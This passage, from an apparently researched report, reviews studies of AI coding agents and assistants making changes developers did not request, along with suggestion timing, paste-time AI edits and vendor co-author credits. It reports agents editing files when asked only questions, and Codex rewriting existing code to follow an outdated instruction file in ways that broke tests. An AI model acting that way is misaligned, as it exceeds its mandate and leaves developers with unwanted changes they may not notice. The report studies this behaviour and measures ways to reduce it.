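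Do and colleagues also tried to prevent these changes by giving the agent written rules, such as inspecting the relevant files first, or narrower tools, including one that can replace only the body of a single function. They tested both with smolagents, another open-source agent, running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rules reduced body changes only from 11.94% to 11.72%, while the tools reduced them to 4.67%. When a second model picked only the rules and tools that suited each task, the rate fell to 0.33%.

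OpenHands improved less. The rules made it slightly worse, but the narrower tools cut its rate from 16.89% to 9.61%. The agent could still use its ordinary file editor instead of those tools. Restricting what an agent can write seems more reliable than asking it to be careful, but only if the restriction covers every way of writing to a file.

### Questions that agents treat as requests

A developer who asks a question hasn't asked for an edit. For *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), Lim and Neo took 100 real Claude Code sessions, cut each off partway through, and had an AI model continue the conversation in the user's place. In one scenario, this simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, and the researchers checked whether the agent edited, created or deleted any files.

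GPT-5.6 Terra made changes the user had not asked for in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. In one session, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen to let a program continue after a failure instead of stopping. Kimi K3 told the user they were right, then edited three files.

A person who reviewed ten of these sessions agreed with the AI judge on seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments, a Markdown document or a file of background notes, and the reviewer didn't think this mattered. Lim and Neo point out that their definition covers any file, so the judge had applied it correctly. They estimate that about 55% of the judge's positive findings would stand if only edits to working code counted. Applying that rate to all three models would reduce their counts to roughly 3, 8 and 17. Ten sessions are too few for a firm correction, but the counts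 depend heavily on whether edits to comments and documents are included.

Some of these edits may also have been reasonable guesses. In all of the original sessions, the agent had written every line of the committed code, so the developers were used to getting changes by chatting. A developer who asks such an agent "why is this slow?" may well want it fixed. In one session, Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning that a question "might be inviting a solution". But when it is unclear whether the user wants a change, the agent can answer the question and offer to make the change. Offering first delays a wanted change by a few seconds but avoids leaving the user with three edited files they didn't want.

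### Outdated instruction files

Many projects also give agents instructions in a file, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code or `AGENTS.md` for Codex, that describes how the team writes code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what happens when this file is out of date. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. For instance, the instruction might be to report progress with `print`, while every module used a logging library. They then asked agents to add a new feature, without mentioning conventions.

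Claude Code never rewrote the existing code. It usually followed the outdated file when writing new code, and it pointed out the conflict with the existing code in 79 of 80 final replies. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80. In 20 of those 80 runs, it also rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, typically removing about 200 lines across nine files. When the researchers restored the project's original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

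One added sentence stopped the rewriting by instructing agents to follow the existing code wherever it disagrees with the documentation and to list each inconsistency in the final reply. With that instruction, Codex CLI rewrote nothing in another 80 runs, all the tests passed, and both agents reported the conflicts every time.

This sentence worked better than the written rules tested by Do and colleagues, which barely helped. Their rules were general advice about working carefully, whereas this sentence settled one particular conflict, and a specific rule is easier to follow. The models given this sentence were also newer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

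The developer had arguably consented to the rewriting. The team wrote the rule, kept it in the project and let agents read it at the start of every session. That makes the rule a standing permission, and the team can hardly blame an agent for following it. The rule also meets two of the conditions that make a formatter's silent edits acceptable, since the team chose it and anybody can read it.

This argument is reasonable for the new code. A developer who asks for a feature and has a file saying "use `print`" should not be surprised to get `print`, even if they forgot the line was there. But the permission is weak, because the code shows that the team has since changed its mind. The developer may also never have read the file, especially if a colleague wrote it a year earlier.

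The argument fails for the existing code. A rule about how to report progress covers the messages an agent adds, not the ones already there, and the feature request didn't include converting those either. Teams often apply a new convention only to new work because converting old code is risky. Someone normally decides when to take that risk, but nobody had done so in these 20 runs.

An agent that finds such a conflict can ask which convention to follow. The agents in this experiment couldn't ask because they were running unattended, so the best they could do was make the smaller change and report the conflict. Claude Code did that, and the developer learned that the rule was out of date and could correct it.

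The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers created a conflict in every project and the 20 rewrites came from only 12 of the 40 projects. But real instruction files do go out of date. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company projects in which teams had never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration files after adding them.

### Why the rates differ

These studies disagree mainly because they count different things. The table shows how each study's method would probably treat two edits from the retry-loop example.

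| Study | The 30-second timeout | The new quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Counts only if the developer objects in the chat | Counts only if the developer objects in the chat |
| Nanda and colleagues | Counts if the AI classifier thinks it goes beyond the request | Counts if the AI classifier thinks they go beyond the request |
| Qu and colleagues | Counts only if the scenario ruled it out beforehand | Counts only if the scenario ruled them out beforehand |
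| Do and colleagues, code generation | Doesn't count, because the agent may write the function's code as it likes | Probably don't count, because the comparison looks at the structure of the code |
| Lim and Neo, questions only | Doesn't count, because the user asked for a change | Don't count, because the user asked for a change |
| Xu and Wu, rewritten code | Doesn't count, because it removes only one line | Count, because they remove more than 20 lines |

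The measure in the last row, whether an agent removed 20 or more existing lines, is a fair sign that it has rewritten a module, and it worked well in that experiment. But it can go wrong elsewhere. In `fetch.py`, it would flag sixty lines with harmless punctuation changes and miss the edit that makes the program wait twice as long.

The studies also use different denominators. Tang and colleagues report overreach as a share of complaints, Nanda and colleagues report unrequested changes as a share of runs, and the benchmarks report a share of scenarios designed to tempt the agent. The rates of eight overreach episodes per 100 sessions and unrequested changes in 6.62% of runs measure different things. The first includes only actions that a developer objected to, and a session can contain several. The second counts each run at most once, whether or not anyone objected.

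Rates also vary by model. Kimi K3 edited files in response to questions about five times as often as GPT-5.6 Terra, and the two Claude models at Meta differed by about a fifth. Some of the figures are for older models. Sonnet 4.5, which changed docstrings in 2.17% of runs, is an earlier version of the Sonnet 5.5 that Xu and Wu tested. The same model can also behave differently in different tools. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands.

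So a single percentage for "AI assistants" would mean very little. Judging by the Meta figure, unrequested changes occur in roughly one in fifteen runs during ordinary work. Someone who uses an agent all day would see them regularly, though most diffs they check would contain none.

### Measuring the real rate

A better measurement would start with a random sample of real sessions from developers who had agreed to take part. For each session, the researchers would collect the developer's instructions, any instruction files and the full diff. Two experienced programmers, working separately and without knowing which tool had made the changes, would mark every edit as requested, needed for the request, or neither. They would also mark whether the edit changed what the program does, so that edits to quotation mark style would be counted separately from edits to timeouts.

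Two reviewers are necessary because people disagree about whether an agent has overstepped. In the check by Qu and colleagues, one reviewer thought the agent had overstepped in 15 of 50 runs, and the other thought so in 19. The reviewers would sometimes have to ask the developer what the task needed.

As in the trial of approval methods proposed earlier, the researchers would then ask each developer what the agent had changed. They would also ask whether the developer had wanted each unrequested edit. These questions should come soon after the developer finishes reviewing the work, not before, because someone who expects them will read more carefully than usual.

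If the true rate is around 7%, about 1,100 sessions would be enough to estimate it to within 1.5 percentage points. Comparing tools or models would require that many sessions for each one, preferably on similar tasks. Reviewing the sessions would be slow and expensive, but some of the data already exists, since the SWE-chat logs link public sessions to the commits they produced.

The same sample would help researchers estimate how many unwanted edits occur in larger collections of chat logs. If the reviewers found 80 unwanted edits and developers had complained about 20 of them, researchers could multiply the number of complaints about unwanted edits in a larger collection by four. They would need to update the multiplier regularly, because it would grow if developers read less of the assistant's code and so complained about a smaller share of the unwanted edits.

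## When do unrequested suggestions help, and when do they disrupt?

When an assistant finds a possible unrequested improvement, it can suggest the change or make it. The developer can review a suggestion at a glance and perhaps respond with a keystroke, and the file stays the same unless they accept it. If the assistant makes the change itself, the developer has to find it, judge it and perhaps undo it. Making an unrequested change therefore requires much more confidence that it is right than suggesting one does.

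### Horvitz's rule

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz worked out how sure a program should be before it acts on a guess about what its user wants. He hoped to combine the approaches that Shneiderman and Maes had defended in their debate. His test case was LookOut, which read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

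Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, B the benefit of acting if they do, and C the cost of acting if they don't. The rule then takes two lines:

- The expected gain from acting is pB − (1 − p)C.
- This is positive when p is greater than C / (C + B).

The table applies the rule to a coding assistant. The figures for B and C are invented and are in minutes of the developer's time.

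| What the assistant does | B | C | Needs p above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a suggestion that the developer can dismiss | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Edits the file, and the developer notices if the edit is wrong | 2 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Edits the file, and the developer doesn't notice if the edit is wrong | 2 | 60 | 0.97 |

A correct suggestion saves slightly less time than a correct edit because the developer has to read and accept it. But a wrong suggestion wastes only 15 seconds, whereas somebody may spend an hour tracing a wrong edit that nobody noticed. The easier a change is to see, the less confident the assistant needs to be. But it can't know in advance which edits the developer will notice. If developers notice half of the wrong edits, each wrong edit wastes an average of 34 minutes, and the assistant needs to be 94% confident before editing.

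These thresholds compare each action with doing nothing, but an assistant that can edit a file can usually make a suggestion instead. Horvitz includes a similar third option, asking the user, which gives one threshold for asking and a higher one for acting. With the figures above, a correct edit saves only half a minute more than a correct suggestion, while a wrong edit wastes at least 7.75 minutes more than a wrong suggestion. Editing is therefore better than suggesting only if p is above 0.94, even when the developer is certain to notice a mistake. If the developer won't notice, p has to be above 0.99.

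In the retry-loop example, the agent has no information about how fast the server normally responds. Suppose it estimates a one-in-three chance that the developer wants a 30-second timeout. That is high enough to suggest the timeout but far too low to write it to `fetch.py`. But if the project already has a formatting rule, the chance that the developer wants the new quotation marks is close to 1 and a mistake would do almost no harm, so the agent could reasonably change them without asking.

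The low threshold for suggestions depends on developers reading them. If they accept one in every hundred wrong suggestions without noticing the mistake, and lose an hour each time, a wrong suggestion wastes about 0.85 minutes on average and the threshold rises from 0.14 to 0.36. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should then be surer before it acts.

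Someone who thinks developers must approve every edit could still object to the whole calculation. A developer may want a change but still resent finding it in the file, and an assistant that is 99% sure what the developer would say hasn't asked them. Using the rule to predict when unrequested help is likely to save time doesn't establish that the developer agreed to it.

### Trials of assistants that act first

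Researchers call an assistant proactive if it offers or gives help before anyone asks. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues had 18 computer science students write small Python programs with three versions of one assistant. The first responded only to requests. The second also sent messages and edited the code unasked, without showing where it was working. The third did the same but showed its own cursor and attached conversations to the relevant code.

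| | Responds to requests | Acts unasked, hidden | Acts unasked, visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to interpret each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Disruption, rated from 1 to 7 | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the assistant's actions, rated from 1 to 7 | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

The students spent less time on each response from the proactive versions but didn't finish their programs significantly sooner. They also found both proactive versions more disruptive. Pu and colleagues conclude that making the assistant visible reduced the disruption, but the drop in the rating, from 4.61 to 3.78, could be due to chance. The evidence on awareness is a little better. Students were significantly less aware of what the hidden assistant was doing than of what the first version was doing, but their awareness of the visible assistant didn't differ significantly from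 their awareness of either. One student said that not seeing which code the hidden assistant had changed made working with it chaotic.

The proactive versions intervened 398 times. Students used 212 of the interventions, found 48 disruptive, and ignored or missed the other 138. If those 138 did no harm, the unrequested help was worthwhile unless a disruption did more than 4.4 times as much harm as a useful intervention did good. But the students may have missed some edits among the 138, and a missed edit can cause harm much later.

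Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, tested an assistant that made unrequested suggestions. It showed short summaries in a chat panel, and the code didn't change until the user copied a suggestion or accepted a diff. Each of 65 students worked for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three versions of the proactive assistant. Their programs passed about 12% to 18% more of the tests with the proactive versions.

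Unlike the proactive assistant, however, the ordinary chatbot couldn't see the students' code, and one participant called it "pretty useless" for this reason. Some of the improvement must come from access to the code, and a chatbot with the same access might have helped as much without interrupting.

The comparison among the proactive versions is fairer, because all three could see the code. Two of them waited at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions, and 80% to 90% of the students who used them preferred them to the chatbot. The third waited only 5 seconds and showed five suggestions at a time instead of three, and only 47% of its users preferred it to the chatbot. Students who used the third version still passed almost 12% more tests with it than with the chatbot, so a company that measured only output would have concluded that this version was fine.

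The two studies differ on whether an assistant should interrupt when the user stops typing. Chen and colleagues' assistant made suggestions at that point, and most users were happy with this. Pu and colleagues found that students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard and wanted to try the problem themselves before getting help. Chen's assistant put a summary in a side panel, where it was easy to ignore, whereas Pu's could start changing the code. A badly timed offer is less of a nuisance than a badly timed edit, as Horvitz's rule would predict.

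Professional developers also seem to care about timing. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added a proactive assistant to an editor made by JetBrains and recorded how developers used it over five days of their own work. Fifteen developers completed the study. The assistant made 229 offers to improve the quality of their code, at three kinds of moment:

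| When the assistant made the offer | Offers | Developer opened it | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After an unclear request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

A developer who has just made a commit has finished a piece of work and may be ready to review it. One participant compared the offer that followed a rejected edit to an advertisement. But the assistant also made different offers at these moments, proposing a review after a commit and another attempt at the same edit after a rejection. A trial would have to make the same offer at different moments to separate the effect of timing from that of the offer.

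Developers responded to code suggestions in 45.4 seconds on average when the assistant started the conversation and in 101.4 seconds when they started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues see the shorter time as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. It could also mean that the suggestions were simpler or that developers read them less carefully, especially since timing ended only when a developer accepted or copied the code. Only 27% of the participants considered the suggestions reliable. One participant had to undo a suggestion that "messed up the code file" and paste it into the right place by hand.

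### How often developers accept the next edit

Tools that suggest a developer's next edit make far more unrequested offers than these experimental assistants did. Cursor's tool, Tab, makes a prediction whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day.

Developers seem to accept about a quarter of the suggestions they see. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) reports a 23.8% acceptance rate for an edit-prediction model in everyday use, and a faster replacement did about as well. *NES* (2025) reports "equivalent" acceptance rates of 43.44% for edits and 51.55% for jumps to another place in the code. These are the raw rates, about 24% and 28%, multiplied by 1.84, the average number of lines developers accepted at a time.

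An acceptance rate of a quarter is above the 14% threshold in the invented example, but an average can hide many bad suggestions. Suppose a tool shows equal numbers of two kinds of suggestion, and developers accept 45% of the first kind and 3% of the second. The average is 24%, but the tool should never show the second kind because its acceptance rate is below the threshold.

Cursor has trained its model to decide whether to show each suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified example in which the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one they reject, and gets nothing for making no suggestion. A model trained to maximise this score should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This is Horvitz's rule with a B of 0.75 and a C of 0.25. Cursor's actual scoring also depends on the size of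 the suggestion.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplied together, these changes mean users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, so the company removed a fifth of the interruptions with no apparent downside.

Copilot has changed in a similar way. In April 2025, GitHub released a model that showed 17.9% more next edit suggestions. The acceptance rate rose by 10% and people hid suggestions less often, but developers complained that there were too many. The next model, in May, showed 18.8% fewer suggestions and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%, so developers accepted almost the same number. In November, GitHub cut the number shown by another 24.5% and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%, so developers accepted about 4% fewer. GitHub publishes only the changes in these rates, and the models also improved in other ways. Still,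 the complaints in April show that acceptance can rise while people become more annoyed.

Developers also disagree about how often they want suggestions. Some told GitHub that Copilot interrupted too early, and others wanted it to suggest edits continuously. The VS Code team (2026) had a related problem with suggestions for distant parts of a file. Its model was "too eager to jump", even when its prediction was roughly right, because the training data contained too few examples in which the right choice was not to jump.

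The gap between suggestions may also matter. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers tended to accept suggestions that came after a longer interval. This fits with the students in Chen and colleagues' study preferring the slower assistants, though people who pause for longer may simply need more help.

*Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) reports higher figures for a Google tool that suggests fixes when tests fail. Developers applied 59.69% of the fixes they previewed in Google's code editor and 37.84% of those they previewed in its review tool. These figures cover only developers who had a failing test and had chosen to look at the fix, and who were therefore much more likely to want it. Some of the proposed fixes would still have made the test pass by undoing the change the developer was trying to make. If an assistant applied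 such a fix silently, it would delete the developer's work, whereas a developer who saw it as a suggestion would lose a few seconds.

### Suggestions that overwrite typing

A suggestion is easy to dismiss only if the developer can't accept it by accident. In Thurrott's *Microsoft Scales Back the GitHub Copilot Interruptions in Visual Studio*, a writer who also programs complains that Copilot often offered code that partly matched what he was typing and then completed it for him, "overwriting what I was doing". He doesn't say which key he had pressed. Tab accepts Copilot's suggestions, but programmers also use it to indent lines and accept the editor's ordinary completions, so a fast typist could easily accept AI-written code without meaning to.

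Microsoft introduced next edit suggestions in Visual Studio on 9 June 2025. About ten weeks later, Microsoft's *Better Control over Your Copilot Code Suggestions* (2025) announced several ways to reduce the interruptions. Developers can now:

- make completions wait for a pause in typing
- turn off automatic completions and request one with Alt and the comma or full stop key
- hide next edit suggestions behind a mark in the margin until they click it or press Tab
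- accept a completion one word or one line at a time

Each setting changes the calculation differently. A developer who presses a key for a suggestion almost certainly wants one, so p is close to 1. The mark in the margin makes a wrong guess less disruptive, since the developer can ignore it without reading any code. Accepting one word at a time lets people keep the good part of a suggestion that goes wrong halfway through. This fits Horvitz's advice that an uncertain program should do less but do it correctly.

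Microsoft says it made these changes because of user feedback. Automatic completions are still the default, so developers who don't like them have to find the setting.

### Counting later corrections

None of these trials followed the code after the session to see how much of it needed fixing. A trial that measures only speed could therefore reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose each accepted suggestion saves 1.5 minutes, but 3% of them contain a mistake that later takes an hour to repair. Repairs would take an average of 1.8 minutes per accepted suggestion, so the assistant would waste time overall, even though every developer worked faster during the trial.

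A better trial would randomly assign each session to one of three conditions. In the first, the assistant would respond only to requests. In the second, it would also offer unrequested changes as suggestions. In the third, it would write those changes directly to the file and list them afterwards. The researchers would time the work, follow the code for several months, and record how long people spent reversing or repairing each change. They could then replace the invented values of B and C with measured ones.

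The trial would need to be large because serious mistakes are rare. If 3% of accepted suggestions in a sample of 1,000 needed a repair, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 4%. In this example, the assistant would save time at 2% but waste it at 4%, so even 1,000 suggestions might not be enough.

The companies that make these tools could collect a sample of this size quickly. Besides acceptance rates, GitHub's *The road to better completions* lists "accepted-and-retained characters", a measure of how much text developers accept and then keep. This is better than counting acceptances alone, but people also keep mistakes they haven't noticed, so the 30-second timeout would count as a success until the server failed. The researchers would also need experienced programmers to check a random sample of the retained code.

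## How default settings shape what developers notice when they paste code

Developers also add AI-written code to a file by pasting it from a chatbot or a website. They usually expect to see the text they copied, but many editors change it during the paste. Default settings largely determine whether the developer notices the changes.

### Between the paste key and the screen

The simplest thing an editor can do is insert pasted text unchanged, though some developers find this annoying. In *Dumb question*, a thread on Cursor's forum, someone complained about having to indent a whole pasted block by hand. A reply shared an AI model's advice to turn on VS Code's "format on paste" setting.

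Other editors adjust the layout of pasted code automatically. JetBrains' *Smart Keys* lists four options for IntelliJ IDEA, the company's Java editor: leave the text alone, shift the block as a whole, indent each line separately, or reformat everything to match the project's style.

An editor may also escape characters, replacing each one that has a special meaning with a code that stands for it. In C# documentation comments, for example, `<` begins a tag, so an editor may turn a pasted `<` into `&lt;`. This helps if the developer pasted "a < b" but breaks the comment if they pasted a tag.

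If the pasted code uses something from another file, the editor can add the missing import. If that something isn't available outside its own file, the editor also has to add an export there, so pasting into one file changes both.

VS Code highlights invisible characters and letters that are easily mistaken for others, because an attacker can use them to disguise what code does. The highlighting informs the developer without changing the file.

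Finally, an editor can send the pasted code to an AI model, which may make any of these changes or rewrite the code completely. A model's changes are harder to predict than the others, which follow fixed rules.

### Offers and edits

A feature that is on by default may edit the file or only offer to, and this difference matters more than whether the feature is on.

When a developer pastes JavaScript or TypeScript that needs imports, VS Code shows a small control for choosing between the plain text and a version with the imports added. According to Microsoft's *November 2024 (version 1.96)* (2024), the editor inserts plain text unless the developer chooses otherwise, because Microsoft didn't want to disrupt people's habits. Microsoft's *Editing TypeScript* describes the feature as "enabled by default", which is true of the control but could suggest to readers that VS Code adds the imports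 unasked. Developers can choose to have imports added every time, but the control then no longer appears, so they are neither asked about the imports nor notified of them.

When a developer pastes Java code that refers to classes the file hasn't imported, IntelliJ IDEA adds the import lines automatically, according to JetBrains. Users can instead select "Never", or they can select "Ask", which JetBrains' *Auto Import* describes as a prompt to choose what to import. JetBrains doesn't say which of its four layout choices for pasted code is the default. Koch (2016), in *Prevent RubyMine from reformatting pasted code*, gave the default in RubyMine, the company's Ruby editor, as "Indent Each Line", but that may have changed since.

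When Microsoft launched adaptive paste for Visual Studio 2022 in April 2025, users had to turn it on. Microsoft's *Visual Studio 2026 release notes* (2026) list it as "on by default" in the first release of the 2026 edition, on 11 November 2025. Even when it is on by default, the feature only offers to adapt pasted code.

| Feature | What the editor does by default | If the developer does nothing more |
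|---|---|---|
| Imports on paste in VS Code | Offers to add them | The file gets no new imports |
| Adaptive paste in Visual Studio 2026 | Offers to adapt the code | The pasted code stays as it is |
| Imports on paste in IntelliJ IDEA | Adds them | The file keeps the new imports |

Automatic imports are easy to defend in Java, where the code won't compile without them and there is often only one class the developer could have meant. An added export is harder to defend, because it changes what the rest of the project can use, and the developer probably isn't looking at the file that contains it.

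### Adaptive paste, step by step

Adaptive paste tries to save developers some tedious work. As Wullems (2025), in *Discovering Visual Studio 2026*, points out, pasted code usually needs cleaning up to fix its style, names and small errors. Tran describes how the feature works:

1. The developer pastes at least three lines with Ctrl+V, and the code goes into the file.
2. Visual Studio shows the words "Tab to adapt". If the developer presses Tab, it asks Copilot for an adapted version.
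3. A diff compares the pasted code with the adapted version.
4. The developer accepts the new version or dismisses it.

A developer can skip the second step by pressing Shift+Alt+V or choosing "Paste with Copilot" from the Edit menu. Either one pastes the code and immediately sends the request to Copilot. The developer can still review the diff, but has already agreed to send the code to the model, which is worth considering before pasting a password or a client's confidential code this way.

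Someone who presses Tab to indent a pasted block could accidentally request an adaptation, but their code wouldn't change unless they accepted the diff.

Microsoft's own example shows why the diff is necessary. A developer has a class that needs two methods, `Ceiling`, which rounds numbers up, and `Floor`, which rounds them down. When the developer pastes a copy of the finished `Ceiling` method into the same class, Copilot proposes turning the copy into `Floor`. This is a clever guess, since the class doesn't need two copies of `Ceiling`. But if the editor made the change silently, a developer who had pasted the method for another reason would get code that rounds down instead of up.

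### Pastes that changed more than users expected

In *Unwanted changes copy pasting*, a Cursor user reported that pasting code between files updated the imports and edited other files to export things that had been private. The user couldn't find a setting to stop it. Another user, who was writing TypeScript, had the same problem.

Cursor is based on VS Code, and this sounds very much like VS Code's import feature. Microsoft advertises the added export as a convenience. But VS Code asks first by default, whereas these users describe an automatic change. The thread doesn't establish whether Cursor changed the default, the users changed it and forgot, or another feature was responsible. A reply suggested the setting `typescript.updateImportsOnFileMove.enabled`, but its name refers to moving files. Microsoft documents `typescript.updateImportsOnPaste.enabled` for pasting.

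In *How to turn off CSharpCopyPasteAssist (some sort of automatic smart paste)*, a user of Rider, JetBrains' editor for C#, complained that the editor was escaping the angle brackets in pasted documentation and turning some pasted code into comments. They found the feature's name in the undo history, but found nothing when they searched for it in the settings and on Google. Pasting as plain text avoided the problem but also turned off automatic indentation, which they wanted to keep. Someone replied that earlier versions might show a pop-up asking whether to apply "Smart Paste", and pointed to an existing bug report about the escaping.

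That pop-up would have shown the user the feature's name and let them refuse it. Without the pop-up, they had to notice the damage and trace it to the cause. The damage was obvious here because the comments were full of `&lt;`, but an extra import at the top of a long file is much easier to miss.

Developers can find it hard to tell whether an AI feature is involved. In *Visual Studio 2026*, Naidamast (2026) reports that about half of his pastes corrupt the rest of the document. The only answer, which is AI-generated, suggests turning off adaptive paste to see whether that helps. But Naidamast says the problem has lasted for years and also affected Visual Studio 2022, so adaptive paste, introduced in 2025, is unlikely to be the original cause.

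### Twelve pasted lines

Suppose a developer is writing a C# program that downloads an update and checks that it is genuine. The publisher of the update lists two hashes for it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, which the program can recalculate after the download and compare. The developer's file stores the two published values as `publishedMd5` and `publishedSha256`, and already imports the libraries needed. The developer asks a chatbot for the check and copies its answer:

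```csharp
static async Task<bool> IsGenuine(string url)
{
    using var client = new HttpClient();
    client.Timeout = TimeSpan.FromSeconds(5);
    byte[] data = await client.GetByteArrayAsync(url);

    using var md5 = MD5.Create();
    byte[] hash = md5.ComputeHash(data);
    string actual = Convert.ToHexStringLower(hash);

    return actual == expectedHash;
}
```

These twelve lines have three problems. The chatbot guessed the name `expectedHash`, which doesn't exist in the developer's file. It also used MD5, a hash function that is no longer secure. Attackers can create two different files with the same MD5 hash, so someone who gave the publisher a harmless file could later swap it for a harmful one that passes the check. Finally, the five-second timeout will make the download fail for users with slow connections, although it will probably work on the developer's machine.

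With a plain paste, the editor underlines `expectedHash` in red, and the program won't compile. The developer looks for the right name and finds two, one for each hash function. To choose between them, they have to know which function the snippet uses, so they have a good reason to look at the MD5 line. They may then wonder why the publisher also provides SHA-256, which is more secure, but nothing draws their attention to the timeout.

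Suppose an editor, unlike adaptive paste, sends every paste to a model and writes the repaired version without telling the developer. Because the snippet uses MD5, the model replaces `expectedHash` with `publishedMd5`. The repair is correct, and the program compiles and accepts the genuine update. But the developer never has to choose between the two hashes, because the repair removed the error that would have made them look.

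With a previewed repair, the developer sees the error at first, along with the offer to adapt the code. If they press Tab and the model makes the same repair, they see this diff:

```diff
-    return actual == expectedHash;
+    return actual == publishedMd5;
```

The developer now knows exactly what the model changed and might ask about "Md5". But the model has already answered the question the developer would have had on seeing the compile error, and the diff draws attention to the last line of the method, away from the two lines with more serious problems.

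| What the developer sees | Plain paste | Silent repair | Previewed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong name | A compile error | Nothing | A compile error, then a diff that fixes it |
| The choice between two hashes | They have to make it | Nothing | The model's choice, which they can refuse |
| The weak hash function | No warning | No warning | No warning, unless the model changes it |
| The five-second timeout | No warning | No warning | No warning, unless the model changes it |

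The compile error is an unreliable safeguard. If the file had contained only one published hash, the developer could have corrected the name in a few seconds without thinking about MD5. If the chatbot had guessed the right name, there would have been no error. But the error does show that whoever wrote the snippet hadn't seen the rest of the file, which is a good reason to check the other lines. Once a tool matches the names and style to the file, pasted code looks as if someone wrote it for that project.

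Supporters of silent repair could reply that a good model would also replace MD5 with SHA-256 and raise the timeout, leaving the developer with a safer program than many people would produce by reading the snippet themselves. The tool could provide this benefit and still report the changes. A developer told that the chatbot had chosen an insecure hash function could also check for the same mistake elsewhere.

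Even after a plain paste, a developer may accept a fix before reading the error. In VS Code, next edit suggestions can propose fixes for problems the editor has underlined, such as missing imports, and the developer can accept them with Tab. Microsoft lists the setting for these fixes as on by default. By default, VS Code's agents also diagnose and fix problems in the code they generate, so a developer who gets the same method from an agent may never see the wrong name.

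### Defaults, warnings and the work of adapting code

Research outside programming suggests that many people will keep whatever paste setting they are given. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When people were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors, although changing the answer took only a click. Of those who had to choose without a default, 79% agreed.

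The third group's answers suggest what people want when nobody has chosen for them. The opt-out default came much closer to those preferences than the opt-in default did, so a default can be influential and still be good. If most Java developers would choose automatic imports when asked, JetBrains' default saves them trouble. But people know they are making a decision about organ donation, whereas a developer may not know that a paste setting exists, and the Rider user who wanted to change a default couldn't find the setting.

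Warnings can also influence what developers paste. Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, tested security nudges, which steer people towards a safer choice without removing other options. They trained a neural network to recognise insecure cryptographic code on Stack Overflow, so that the site could warn readers and direct them to safer examples. For 99.37% of the insecure examples, the site already had a similar one with strong cryptography. In a user study, the advice significantly helped people with common, error-prone uses of cryptography in Android apps.

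An editor could do something similar by marking the MD5 line when the developer pastes it and offering SHA-256 instead. This would point the developer directly to the insecure hash, without relying on a wrong variable name to make them look. The warning should appear only on code that is probably insecure, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts. Fischer and colleagues changed the website where people found the code, so we can't tell from their study how the same warning would work in an editor.

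Adapting a snippet by hand may also help people understand it, so they might understand less, without noticing, when a tool does it for them. This would fit Balepur and colleagues' finding that students who had only snippets to work from showed better understanding. But those students also wrote much more of the code, so we can't attribute the difference to adaptation alone.

### Testing what the paste key should do

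None of these studies varied what an editor does when developers paste code, so they can't show whether silent repair makes developers less likely to notice a weak hash function. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning developers to paste the twelve-line snippet with no repair, silent repair or previewed repair, and asking them all to get the update check working.

The silent-repair group would see what developers see when a chatbot guesses the right name, so comparing it with the plain-paste group would show how much the compile error itself makes people read. The researchers would record who replaced MD5 and who changed the timeout, then hide the code and ask which hash function the program uses. The error leads developers to the hash function but not to the timeout, so if the groups differed on both, that would suggest the error makes people read the whole snippet more carefully.

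With about 90 developers in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 45% of one group and 25% of another noticed MD5. As in the trial of approval methods, some of the code should have nothing wrong with it. Participants also shouldn't know beforehand that the study is about security.

That experiment wouldn't show whether developers keep a default because they like it. An editor company could find out by randomly assigning new users different paste settings and checking a month later how many had changed them. Comparing Visual Studio 2022 with the 2026 edition would be less reliable, because much else changed between the two and people who upgrade early may be keener on new features. The company should also ask users what their editor does when they paste. Their answers would help distinguish users who can describe the automatic imports and leave them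 on, probably because they accept them, from users who have never noticed them and so haven't made a choice.

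## Changes that serve the tool's maker: credit lines and promotion

The longer timeout in the retry-loop example was at least an attempt to do what the developer asked. In spring 2026, two Microsoft products made changes unrelated to any request. VS Code began crediting GitHub Copilot as a co-author of people's commits, and Copilot added a product tip to a pull request after a developer asked it only to correct a typo.

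### From "off" to "all" and back

A co-author trailer is a line at the end of a commit message that credits a second author. People usually add one to credit a colleague. With Copilot as the second author, the commit message for the retry loop might look like this:

```
Shorten the waits in the retry loop

Co-authored-by: Copilot <copilot@github.com>
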